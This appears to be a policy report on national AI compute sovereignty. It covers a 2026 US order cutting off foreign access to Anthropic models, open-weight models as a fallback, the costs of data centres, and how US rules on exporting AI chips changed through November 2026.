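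Observers also disagreed about what had happened. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treats the order as a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. An analysis from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a security problem that needs governance and rejects the idea of a kill switch aimed at Europe. But it objects that the order sorted people by nationality rather than by threat, so it covered a French or British security researcher but not an American cybercriminal. For a dependent state, the motive matters mainly because it helps predict how long a cut-off will last. A government worried about a technical flaw has a reason to end the cut-off once the developer fixes the flaw.

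### How much the June case proves

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that an administrative order can remove a hosted model at any time, without notice and usually without any contractual remedy. That is now hard to dispute, but the extent of the harm is less clear. They describe businesses stopping mid-task, and the British MP Al Carns said hospitals had been piloting Fable 5. But the model had been on sale for three days, and its users could switch to other Anthropic models or to a competitor's. No ally has yet lost access to every American model at once after spending years building public services around them.

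The next withdrawal could be narrower and last longer. The June withdrawal cut off Americans too, so the government faced pressure at home, and the heads of companies including Nvidia and Adobe reportedly lobbied for the models' return. Few American customers would notice an order against one foreign country. Such an order would also be easier to carry out if developers built better nationality checks.

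A government can also keep a new model from foreigners by limiting its initial release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in June the US government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. Nobody abroad lost a service, so there was less to protest about. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that June was an aberration, partly because other leading developers have reportedly agreed to let the government approve who may use their strongest models. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) emphasises how often policy reversed. Both readings can be true, so a state trying to plan around American policy has reason to worry about further restrictions and further reversals.

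### Open-weight models as a fallback

An open-weight model is a file of parameters that anyone can download. Once a state has stored the file and has the chips to run it, no supplier can switch the model off. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments keep copies of such models within their own borders, with enough chips to run them, and regularly practise moving critical work onto them. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 similarly directs national-security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control.

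Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran the best test of how good the fallback is. They compared the hacking ability of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, with that of leading hosted models. One exercise used 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, a widely used piece of browser software. Another simulated a company network that an attacker had to cross in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

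| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities exploited to run any code the attacker chose, out of 41 | 0 | about 20 |
| Average step reached in the network, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Attempts that crossed the whole network, out of 10 | 1 | 6 or 7 |

This is a large gap in a field where the stronger side usually wins. It probably overstates what a paying customer would lose, because the testers had turned off the American models' safeguards and so avoided refusals that a customer would meet. It is also weak evidence about ordinary office work, where Woodward and Rogoyski think the fallback may now be a capable general-purpose system instead of a markedly inferior one. The scores date from July, and American developers have released stronger models since.

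Running the fallback takes more hardware than many governments have. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes apiece, and leave no room to process requests. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators. The chips for one such installation would cost a few million dollars, and a country would need many installations to serve its whole public sector. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a domestic system for government and critical infrastructure at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. That is far less than the cost of training a frontier model and keeping up with the leaders, but a state has to spend it before its access is cut off. Running Kimi K3 on a rented American cloud would leave a state as exposed to Washington as it was with Fable 5.

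The other weakness is that the most prominent developers of these models, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, are all Chinese. Beijing could stop them from publishing future models, for instance after someone used one to attack Chinese interests. Washington could also restrict Chinese open-weight models, and was considering doing so, according to reports in July. After those reports, a group writing for 179 founders and member companies urged Washington to keep the models available to American developers. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a broader defence of open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic were making the opposite case to officials that week.

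Nobody can reliably estimate the chance of either restriction, but it probably rises as the models improve. The June order was about hacking ability, which open-weight models are also gaining. Their safeguards are also easier to defeat, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards with further training. A state would be unwise to assume it will always be able to download a model close to the best.

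Neither government can delete a copy of the weights already stored on a disk in Lisbon. A ban on new releases would leave the state with the last model it had saved, which would keep working but fall behind hosted models. Purchased chips also keep working as newer ones overtake them, so a state that holds both weights and chips has time to negotiate, find another supplier or decide which services can manage with less.

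The table compares the forms of access when a supplier state orders a cut-off and the user's own chips are on its own territory.

| Form of access | What the user holds | Who can withdraw it | How fast | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | An account, its own data and saved answers | The developer, the cloud platform or their government | Hours | Other models, if the order spares them |
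| Rented compute | A contract, plus any data and models stored elsewhere | The cloud provider or its government | Minutes to hours | Work the user can move, if another provider has room |
| Owned chips running a hosted model's replacement from stored open weights | The hardware and a copy of the model | Nobody, for what is already installed; supplier states can stop new chips, parts and models | Years of gradual decline | A working model that falls further behind the best |
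| Owned chips without a stored model | The hardware | Supplier states, for new chips, parts and updates | Years of gradual decline | Computing power, but no AI service until the user obtains or trains a model |

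## Compute sovereignty: territory, ownership and chip supply

Chips in a state's own data centre survive a cut-off best, but a data centre can be a state's own in several senses. It may stand on the state's territory, belong to one of its companies, or contain chips that one of its companies designed. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, define compute sovereignty by asking about each of these separately:

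- How much AI compute is on the country's territory?
- What is the nationality of the companies that own the data centres?
- What is the nationality of the companies that supply the accelerators?

Territory, ownership and chip supply matter for different kinds of cut-off. If the machines are on its territory, a government can apply its own laws to them and, if necessary, send in the police. The owner's nationality determines which foreign government can order the owner to close a customer's account, and the chip supplier's nationality determines who can block further shipments.

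### Three levels, three maps

Hawkins and her colleagues reused the method of their 2023 cloud census, adding three European providers (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud) to the six American and Chinese ones. The nine have about 70 percent of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the nine offered 225 cloud regions, of which 132, in 33 countries, had accelerators. Twenty-four of those countries had chips good enough for training, and the other nine had chips suited only to inference. Brazil was the only South American country with an accelerator region, and South Africa the only African one.

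The European Union had 27 of the 132 regions on its territory, compared with 26 in the United States and 22 in China. But European companies ran only six of the 132, while American companies ran 87 and Chinese companies 39, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. Non-European companies therefore ran at least 21 of the EU's 27 regions, even if all six European-run regions were inside the EU. American companies ran at least 61 regions outside the United States.

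Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI regions that a domestic company ran on home soil. The census left out smaller local providers, which may add useful capacity in their home markets.

Only the United States and China have accelerators from domestic suppliers, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a chart based on the Oxford data. Voronoi also attributes over 95 percent of the world's accelerators to American chipmakers, but that figure is probably a share of cloud regions, since the Oxford census doesn't count chips.

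The chip question depends on the supplier's nationality, so Taiwan counts as dependent even though TSMC makes the chips, while the United States counts as independent even though it needs Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. Asking which governments can stop the next delivery would be more useful. No country is fully sovereign by that test, and CNAS says the same about the United States.

Hawkins and colleagues note that attracting data centres makes the supply of compute more secure but uses energy, water and land, and the people who live nearby bear much of the burden.

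### Who runs 775 data centres

The cloud census covers only what nine companies rent out. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) surveys data centres, supercomputers and clouds of every kind outside the United States. In 2024 the research team asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", and searched by hand where it found nothing clear. They then checked the news articles, government announcements and industry reports themselves. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with $360 billion of investment.

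The researchers recorded each project's operator, meaning the company that runs the site or provides cloud services on it. Few projects publish how many chips they have, so the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% | 0% |
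| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run relatively few of the projects, but they account for three-quarters of the investment where the operator is known. Richardson and colleagues put the share under foreign operators at about 53 percent, but they count Chinese companies inside China as foreign. Without those companies, the share is about 49 percent.

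The main weakness in the data is the unidentified operators, which account for roughly $130 billion. If all of them were domestic, domestic companies would be almost as important as American ones. The search question may also have skewed the sample, because it included "partnerships with large companies" as an example. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before most of the current national programmes began.

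Richardson and colleagues estimate how much of the world's compute the US government could claim legal authority over. They start from an outside estimate that 54 percent of world capacity is in the United States and add the American-run share of the rest, which gives 76 percent (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). If American companies also ran three-quarters of the unidentified projects, the result would be about 88 percent. Better data on China would lower the estimate. The researchers warn that a legal claim is not the same as control, which also depends on enforcement, company cooperation and agreements between governments.

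Researchers found American-designed GPUs in every AI project whose chips they could identify. Washington therefore has wider influence over chip supply than over operators.

### Three hard cases

When an American company owns and runs a data centre in an allied country, the host can tax, inspect and regulate it. But the US government can order the company to stop serving a customer. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, it can also compel the company to hand over data in its control, wherever the data are stored. *Sovereign 2.0* (2026) notes that the Canadian government has long distinguished data residency from data sovereignty for this reason. France's cybersecurity agency certifies cloud services partly on how well they protect data from such foreign laws.

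In an emergency, the host could seize the building and the chips, but it might not get the passwords, the encryption keys or the engineers who know how to run the site. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, such as jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the ability to see what a system is doing, make decisions about it and carry them out. The host has considerable legal sovereignty here but very little operational sovereignty. The company's expensive equipment on its territory gives the host some bargaining power, but not much protection against a sudden cut-off.

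A country with a nationally owned data centre full of American chips is less exposed than one that rents computing from a foreign cloud company, because a cut-off would stop new chip deliveries but not existing services. This holds only if local staff can run the site without a foreign company's management software. A state that owns a data centre but pays a foreign cloud company to operate it is nearly as exposed as a tenant, so any assessment of ownership should also consider who operates the site.

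In the third case, a state owns machines in another country. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps backups of important government databases in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, which Luxembourg's authorities may not enter without permission. Estonia has ownership and legal protection, although the machines are on Luxembourg's territory. If an invader or a cyberattack destroyed the original databases, the Estonian state could keep operating from the copies.

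The arrangement suits backups better than AI compute. Immunity keeps out the host's police and courts, but the host still supplies the electricity and the network connection. A backup can survive a week without power, but a hosted public service would stop at once. The guest would also need chips that the supplier state was willing to license for use in the host country. Sovereign Fields' *Global AI Sovereignty Intelligence Map*, a tracking website, reports that the Emirati company G42 has launched "Digital Embassies" in which other states can run AI work on clusters in the Emirates. If G42 owns the machines, its customers are renting compute under a legal promise that depends on the host's willingness to keep it.

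### Four meanings of sovereignty

Governments also disagree about what sovereignty is for. Many writers on the subject borrow from the political scientist Stephen Krasner, who argued in *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999) that the word has four senses and that states often have one kind of sovereignty without another. *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) gives the example of the nineteenth-century Ottoman Empire, which was legally sovereign over its land even though foreign creditors controlled its customs revenue. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) matches all four senses to AI policies.

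| Krasner's sense | What the state has | A policy that serves it |
|---|---|---|
| Interdependence sovereignty | Control over what crosses its borders | Rules that keep citizens' data in the country |
| Domestic sovereignty | Effective authority inside its borders | Public control of data and computing infrastructure |
| Westphalian sovereignty | Freedom from outside powers in its own decisions | Limits on foreign cloud providers |
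| International legal sovereignty | Recognition by other states | Coalitions, such as the small states behind the *AI Playbook* that Singapore and Rwanda developed |

A policy can serve one sense of sovereignty at the expense of another. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would set four levels of requirements for European ownership and location. The strictest would in effect exclude non-European companies from sensitive work, which serves Westphalian sovereignty. For less sensitive work, the act would mostly require that data stay in Europe, so American providers could keep the business. Huynh expects higher costs and weaker services in the protected part of the market, at least at first.

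Malaysia hosts both Amazon and Alibaba data centres. If the United States or China cuts it off, it can turn to the other, but data in those centres may be subject to the laws of both countries. Huynh counts this ability to switch as interdependence sovereignty. That stretches the term, because Malaysia benefits from having a second supplier but doesn't control what either company sends across its border.

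Krasner's scheme is about authority, and it helps explain why two governments can both spend money on "sovereignty" and buy opposite things. Territory, ownership and chip supply are more useful than the scheme for judging whether a hospital's AI system would still work the day after a foreign government ordered a cut-off.

### What national programmes depend on

CNAS's Sovereign AI Index counts government-backed projects since 2023 that aim to build up a country's own compute, models or data. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports 184 such projects in 67 countries by the end of June 2026, up from one in January 2023. Four in ten of those countries had only one project. Infrastructure made up 59 percent of all projects and 80 percent of the new ones in the first half of 2026.

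When CNAS first published the index in April, 69 percent of the infrastructure and model projects disclosed a foreign partner, compared with 63 percent in the August update. In August, four-fifths of the projects with a disclosed foreign partner involved an American company, so about half of all these sovereign projects have a known American partner. Nvidia alone supplies the GPUs for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects.

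The fall from 69 to 63 percent may mean less than it seems to. Around half of the projects added since January disclose no foreign partner, but governments often announce data centres before choosing a chip supplier. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any sovereign compute project outside China doing without American technology in the near term. In its view, a national data centre that replaces an American cloud service moves the dependence to another layer of the technology stack.

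Dependence is more dangerous at some layers than at others. The US government can exploit a country's reliance on an American cloud within hours. If the country moves to American chips in a national data centre, it still depends on the United States, but that dependence would take years to hurt it.

Investment is much more concentrated than projects are. The ten biggest spenders account for roughly 90 percent of disclosed investment, and the UAE and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. These totals combine money spent with money only promised, so they are a better measure of ambition than of installed chips.

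### How much independence to aim for

Full-stack independence means domestic control of every layer from chips to models. The argument for it is that foreign control of even one layer is enough to put pressure on a country. A country might own its data centres, train its engineers and write its own models, and still have to accept the demands of whoever supplies the chips. After the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models, QUT's *The US government can shut off access to AI at will* argued that Australia needs data centres under its own control, AI that doesn't depend on a foreign provider and the freedom to set its own rules.

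Most of the policy literature argues that full independence is out of reach. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* argues that Australia has no credible way to become self-sufficient, because it lacks the necessary concentration of compute, talent and capital. Even meeting all of Australia's inference needs from domestically owned data centres would be inefficient and probably infeasible. CNAS finds that only a few places, such as India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, have working programmes in all three of compute, models and data. None of these four has replaced American accelerators.

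Brookings (2026) calls the alternative "managed interdependence". A government lists its dependencies at each layer, decides which it can afford to reduce, and spreads the rest over several suppliers and partners. It also uses technical standards and purchasing rules so that it can move its work between suppliers.

Singh and Sengupta (2025) formalize a similar argument in *Sovereign AI*. In their model, a government divides its budget between data, compute, models and "norms" (local languages and values). Spending x on compute produces a capacity of C = 1 − e^(−ax), where a measures how well the country turns money into capacity. Returns fall quickly, so if the first $100 million takes a country from 0 to 0.5, the second adds 0.25 and the third 0.125. Sovereignty is a weighted sum of the four scores, and the government should divide its budget so that an extra dollar would add the same amount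 to sovereignty in any of the four areas.

This result depends largely on the weighted sum, which lets high scores in some areas offset low scores in others. With equal weights, a country that scores 0.9 on data, models and norms and zero on compute gets a respectable-looking total of 0.675, but it can't run any of its models if its foreign provider stops serving it. Supporters of full-stack independence in effect judge a country by its lowest score.

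They are right that a foreign supplier can still do harm. But a government also needs to know how fast the harm would come, and partial independence, such as owning chips and storing an open-weight model, can slow it considerably. The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that a group of countries should control a deliberately small amount of compute, enough to make their dependence reversible, because rules with no fallback behind them are easiest to ignore when they matter most.

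This makes managed interdependence the better aim for nearly every state, provided the fallback exists. Splitting work among Microsoft, Google and Amazon guards against a company's failure or a price rise, but not against an order from the US government.

### Sovereignty as a product

Foreign companies now sell much of what governments buy to gain compute sovereignty. Nvidia showed its investors a map of its sovereign AI projects in 2024, and Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI also sell sovereignty offerings. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these can increase domestic control over infrastructure, data and the use of models, but that they often change the form of a buyer's dependence rather than end it. In a passage quoted by CIO Dive, the study also concludes that buyers will "remain structurally dependent" on the sellers for the long term.

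Yew and colleagues worry that the sellers will define sovereignty on their own terms, and they compare the contracts to the concessions that gave foreign companies control of Middle Eastern oil. They suggest measuring how much technology passes to the buyer. CNAS, which wants the United States to become the world's "sovereign partner of choice", recommends using American technology to build up partners' abilities. Those partners would continue to depend on the United States, which is part of the appeal for Washington.

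The objection applies to some products much more than others. A service run by the seller's own staff can stop the day their government orders it. The service can keep running, though without updates, if a local company runs a copy of the software on its own machines, holds the encryption keys and has no live connection to the seller. Both kinds may be marketed as "sovereign". A buyer can check which it has by disconnecting the seller for a week and seeing what still works.

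### What small states can afford

Project budgets give a rough idea of prices, although few of them separate chips from buildings, staff and software.

| Project | What it provides | Disclosed budget | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Compute Initiative, University of Cape Town | Shared servers for about 100 users in the first year and 300 by the third | $4.2 million | CNAS |
| Adastra2, France | 112 AMD accelerators added to a national supercomputer | $26 million | CNAS |
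| IndiaAI Mission | National compute, along with models and tools for Indian languages | $1.14 billion | Singh and Sengupta |
| Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | More than 4,000 Nvidia accelerators in a cloud that Oracle operates | $3.54 billion | CNAS |

The Abu Dhabi budget is up to $885,000 per accelerator, so it must cover a lot besides the cluster. The Cape Town grant would buy about 105 accelerators at $40,000 each if the university spent it on nothing else. That many accelerators would be useful for research but far too few for a national public service.

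Cost estimates for two large sites, Amazon's New Carlisle and Huawei's Horinger, imply roughly $43,000 and $79,000 per H100-equivalent, including the building. At those prices, a reserve of 1,000 H100s would cost between $43 million and $79 million, and a small buyer would probably pay more. The reserve could run about 15 copies of an open-weight model the size of Kimi K3, for which Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators per copy. Electricity would add between $1 million and $2 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The state would also have to replace the chips eventually and pay engineers whom private companies also want to hire.

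A reserve of this size is within reach of many middle-income countries, though not of the poorest. According to the World Bank, low-income countries had less than 0.1 percent of the world's co-location data-centre capacity in 2025. The Bank advises governments to weigh domestic data centres against importing compute. Richardson and colleagues found reports of delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks for 12 percent of the local projects they studied, and for 30 percent of those in Malaysia and Pakistan.

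Some states accept a weaker model in return for control. Switzerland's Apertus model, which was trained from scratch, is well behind the leading models. The canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the adapted model does this better than one of Meta's Llama models.

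## How the United States decides who may buy AI chips

The American rules on which states need permission to buy AI chips have changed since the start of 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted buyers mainly by country, but the government never enforced it. A draft rule reported in March 2026 sorted them by order size, but the government withdrew it within weeks. The rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for chips going to a list of countries, and to data centres anywhere in the world that serve Chinese companies on a large scale.

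### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States began restricting AI chip exports in 2022, targeting China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the restrictions to several dozen other countries, many in the Middle East and Central Asia, partly to stop chips from reaching China through those countries. Most other countries could still buy the chips freely.

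The Biden administration reversed this starting point in its last full week, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*. Every export of an advanced AI chip would need a licence, whatever its destination, unless an exception applied. In effect the exceptions divided the world into three groups:

- The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Britain, Germany and Taiwan, could get chips almost without limit.
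- China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could get practically none.
- Everyone else, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore, could get a limited number.

Each country in the middle group had a basic cap equivalent to about 50,000 H100s in total from 2025 through 2027. Buyers that wanted no more than about 1,700 a year could use a separate exception, and those chips did not count towards the cap. Cloud companies that met strict security standards could apply to build beyond the cap. Those based in the United States or one of the 18 favoured countries could put up to 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its country's cap.

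The caps were meant to leave smugglers fewer chips to divert and to keep the largest training sites in the United States and allied countries. The exceptions gave everyone else a reason to accept American security conditions. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes their aim as giving access to companies and destinations willing to follow the safeguards. The rule also created the first export controls on the weights of leading closed models (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025).

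Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in the middle group. The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement, arguing that selling chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. The Polish government protested too. A Polish company faced a cap that a German competitor in the same single market did not, and nobody had accused Poland of passing chips to China. Nvidia also criticized the rule, which would have limited its sales.

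On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also mentions protests from allies and industry as background to the decision.

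The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and companies could not be sure which parts still applied. As late as 31 May 2026, BIS had to issue guidance confirming that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed a licence for advanced chips wherever they operated. That requirement dated from 2023, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

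### A draft based on the size of the order

While other countries waited for a replacement, the government relaxed its policy towards China. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed it would refuse licences for chips about as powerful as the H200. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. The conditions, published in the Federal Register, limit total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive and require buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users.

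The replacement that leaked in March would have applied more scrutiny to larger orders. *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, a Tom's Hardware article drawing on Reuters, describes quick approval for up to 1,000 of the GPUs in Nvidia's GB300 systems. Buyers of more than that would have needed the Commerce Department's approval before applying for a licence. They would also have had to disclose how they used the chips and let American officials inspect the site. Press accounts describe another threshold at about 100,000 chips.

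For sales of 200,000 chips to one organisation in one country, the buyer's government would have had to negotiate with Washington and give national-security assurances, and the buyer would have had to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States. The Commerce Department wanted to apply generally the terms it had agreed for sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Those terms reportedly required a dollar of investment in the United States for every dollar spent in the buyer's own country.

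Such terms would have required the buyer to raise twice the capital and put half of what it built in the United States, where the government could freeze it in a dispute. Tom's Hardware concludes that the terms would have doubled the buyer's costs, but this overstates the burden because the extra money would have bought an asset that may earn a return.

The draft disappeared from the government's regulatory tracking site in mid-March without explanation. An American official told Reuters that it had never got beyond an early stage.

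### The rule of November 2026

BIS released the current rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Department used its powers under a 2018 law to skip the usual notice-and-comment period. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, but they have to comply in the meantime.

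The timing was partly due to allegations against Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. According to Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reports days earlier had alleged that the company passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) A foreign government that wants the terms changed may therefore have to persuade officials outside the agency that grants the licences.

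**The country list.** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. Exporters again need licences for the older country groups, which cover states that raise national-security or missile concerns and those under an arms embargo. The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Poland and Switzerland, whose chip imports the Diffusion Rule would have capped, are not on the list.

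In the five added countries, companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States need no licence, provided the exporter reports the shipment. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia while a Malaysian company waited for BIS to decide on its licence. The exemption is based on the assumption that American companies are less likely to divert chips and easier to punish if they do. It also gives them a commercial advantage, because a host government that wants compute quickly has a reason to choose an American owner. The compute is then on the host's territory, but the United States can still order the owner to stop serving a customer.

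**Data centres that serve Chinese companies.** Under the earlier rules, a Chinese company could not import a restricted chip but could rent one in Johor, because BIS did not treat remote use as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes the new rule as narrowing that position without wholly overturning it. The rule mostly leaves remote use alone and controls the chips instead. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. If the data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale.

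This control applies worldwide, and BIS reviews applications case by case. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people.

A country might try to avoid the list by designing its own accelerator and having it made in Taiwan. Factories already have to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise, and the November rule gives them fewer ways to do so when the designer is based in a country that needs a licence. A Malaysian or Brazilian designer may therefore have to satisfy the same agency as a buyer of Nvidia chips.

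The rule also puts pressure on governments. BIS lists possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower place in the export control system. The threat gives these governments a reason to order inspections, and their police and customs officers can inspect a warehouse in Jakarta, for example, far more easily than American officials can.

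### How many chips count as significant

The rule sets the limit for significant compute at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the number of bits makes results for different number formats roughly comparable. If a chip supports several formats, the highest result counts.

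An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. It takes roughly 760 H100s to reach the threshold of 12,000,000. The B300, the GPU in the GB300 systems of the March draft, can perform about 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers. Its TPP is about 60,000, so 200 chips reach the threshold. Nvidia sells B300s in racks of 72, so three racks exceed it.

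| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Chips to reach the November threshold | Chips to reach the Diffusion Rule's basic country cap (790 million TPP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 760 | 50,000 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 22,000 |
| B300 | 60,000 | 200 | 13,000 |

The threshold is low for training. SK Telecom used at least 1,024 GPUs to train its A.X K1 model, and the largest American sites have more than a thousand times the permitted amount. The threshold restricts inference less, since 760 H100s could run about 11 copies of an open-weight model the size of Kimi K3. TPP measures speed, so the rule limits how much compute Chinese companies can use at once but not how long they can use it.

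Morrison Foerster says the count covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones, meaning sites networked to work as a unit. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. Those chips would be useful for answering customers' requests but awkward for training one large model, which needs fast connections between all the chips. The firm advises the industry to consider commenting on both the threshold and how sites are added up.

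### What happened to orders already placed

Suppliers at first treated the licence requirement much like a ban. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites a South Korean press report that Nvidia had its manufacturers stop sending AI servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro reportedly warned buyers in the region that they could not deliver existing orders. Banks put loans for related projects on hold, and some operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. All this happened within three weeks of the announcement. Chips already installed kept running, but a data centre with only part of its equipment earns little.

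It is harder to judge how well the rule is targeted. Nanos and colleagues, whose company sells data on the chip supply chain, found that China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it ships them, so most of the difference is hardware that passed through other countries. Much of it could be ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But the servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests AI hardware.

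That is good evidence of a problem in Malaysia and Indonesia, but not in Brazil. The same analysts believe the United States itself is the largest source of re-exported chips, a problem that no list of foreign countries can fix. They also note that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

### The American AI Exports Program

The government also promotes the sales it licenses. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications. Federal agencies can support the chosen packages with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The goal is for other countries to build on American technology before they come to rely on Chinese suppliers.

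The program does not exempt anyone from export controls. One part of the Commerce Department could back a package for Thailand while another was still deciding whether to grant it a licence.

The program's early results were modest. The department spent the autumn of 2025 asking industry how the packages should work. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, officials were still announcing new parts of the program, including a scheme to bring in companies from partner countries and a volunteer corps to help deploy the technology, but they had not yet announced a delivered package. Later sales will be hard to credit to the program because American companies were already partners in about half of the sovereign AI projects that CNAS counted. A better test would be whether the program wins customers who would otherwise have bought from Huawei, or poorer countries that could not have bought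 at all.

### Lists, thresholds and bargains compared

A government planning a data centre needs to know whether it will be able to get chips in two years. Size thresholds help most with this, because a buyer can work out in advance what its order will require. Under the March draft, up to 1,000 chips for a university or a small state's reserve would have qualified for quick approval. Thresholds also let the United States spend less effort on small orders and concentrate its bargaining power on the few buyers who want enormous clusters. However, companies can get around them by dividing a large order among several buyers.

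A limit set in TPP allows fewer chips with each generation, as the table shows, while a limit set in numbers of chips allows more computing power. Measured in TPP, the March draft's highest step, 200,000 chips, was about fifteen times the Diffusion Rule's basic country cap.

Country lists are easy to read, but buyers can't count on them staying the same. Buyers in Brazil had three days' notice that they would need licences, and a country can move between groups, as the United Arab Emirates did in July 2026. A list gives the United States leverage over governments that are not on it yet, because each has a reason to police its own companies. It also restricts honest buyers along with smugglers. A list of five countries is much easier to defend than the Diffusion Rule, which gave well over a hundred governments, many of them allies, the same grievance at once and didn't survive.

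When the United States negotiates chip sales case by case, it can ask for whatever the buyer has to offer, such as investment, inspections or weaker ties to China. This approach gives it the most leverage over each buyer, but also makes the terms hardest for buyers to predict. Rich states with spare electricity may do well in such talks. Poor states have little to trade, so a published threshold would help them more than the chance to negotiate.

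The November rule uses a list and a threshold to determine who must apply, but officials decide whether to approve each application. As of early December, BIS had no record of decisions under the rule that a Malaysian company could use to judge its chances. Until there is one, buyers in the five countries face most of the uncertainty of a negotiated deal, with no government agreement to rely on.

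### How the five countries responded

None of the five governments announced retaliation in the first weeks. Singapore said it did not condone companies using their links with the country to get round other states' laws. It also began talks with American officials and affected companies, according to Ang. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country was prepared for the rule, did not want to be a transit point for American chips going to China and would look more closely at data centres.

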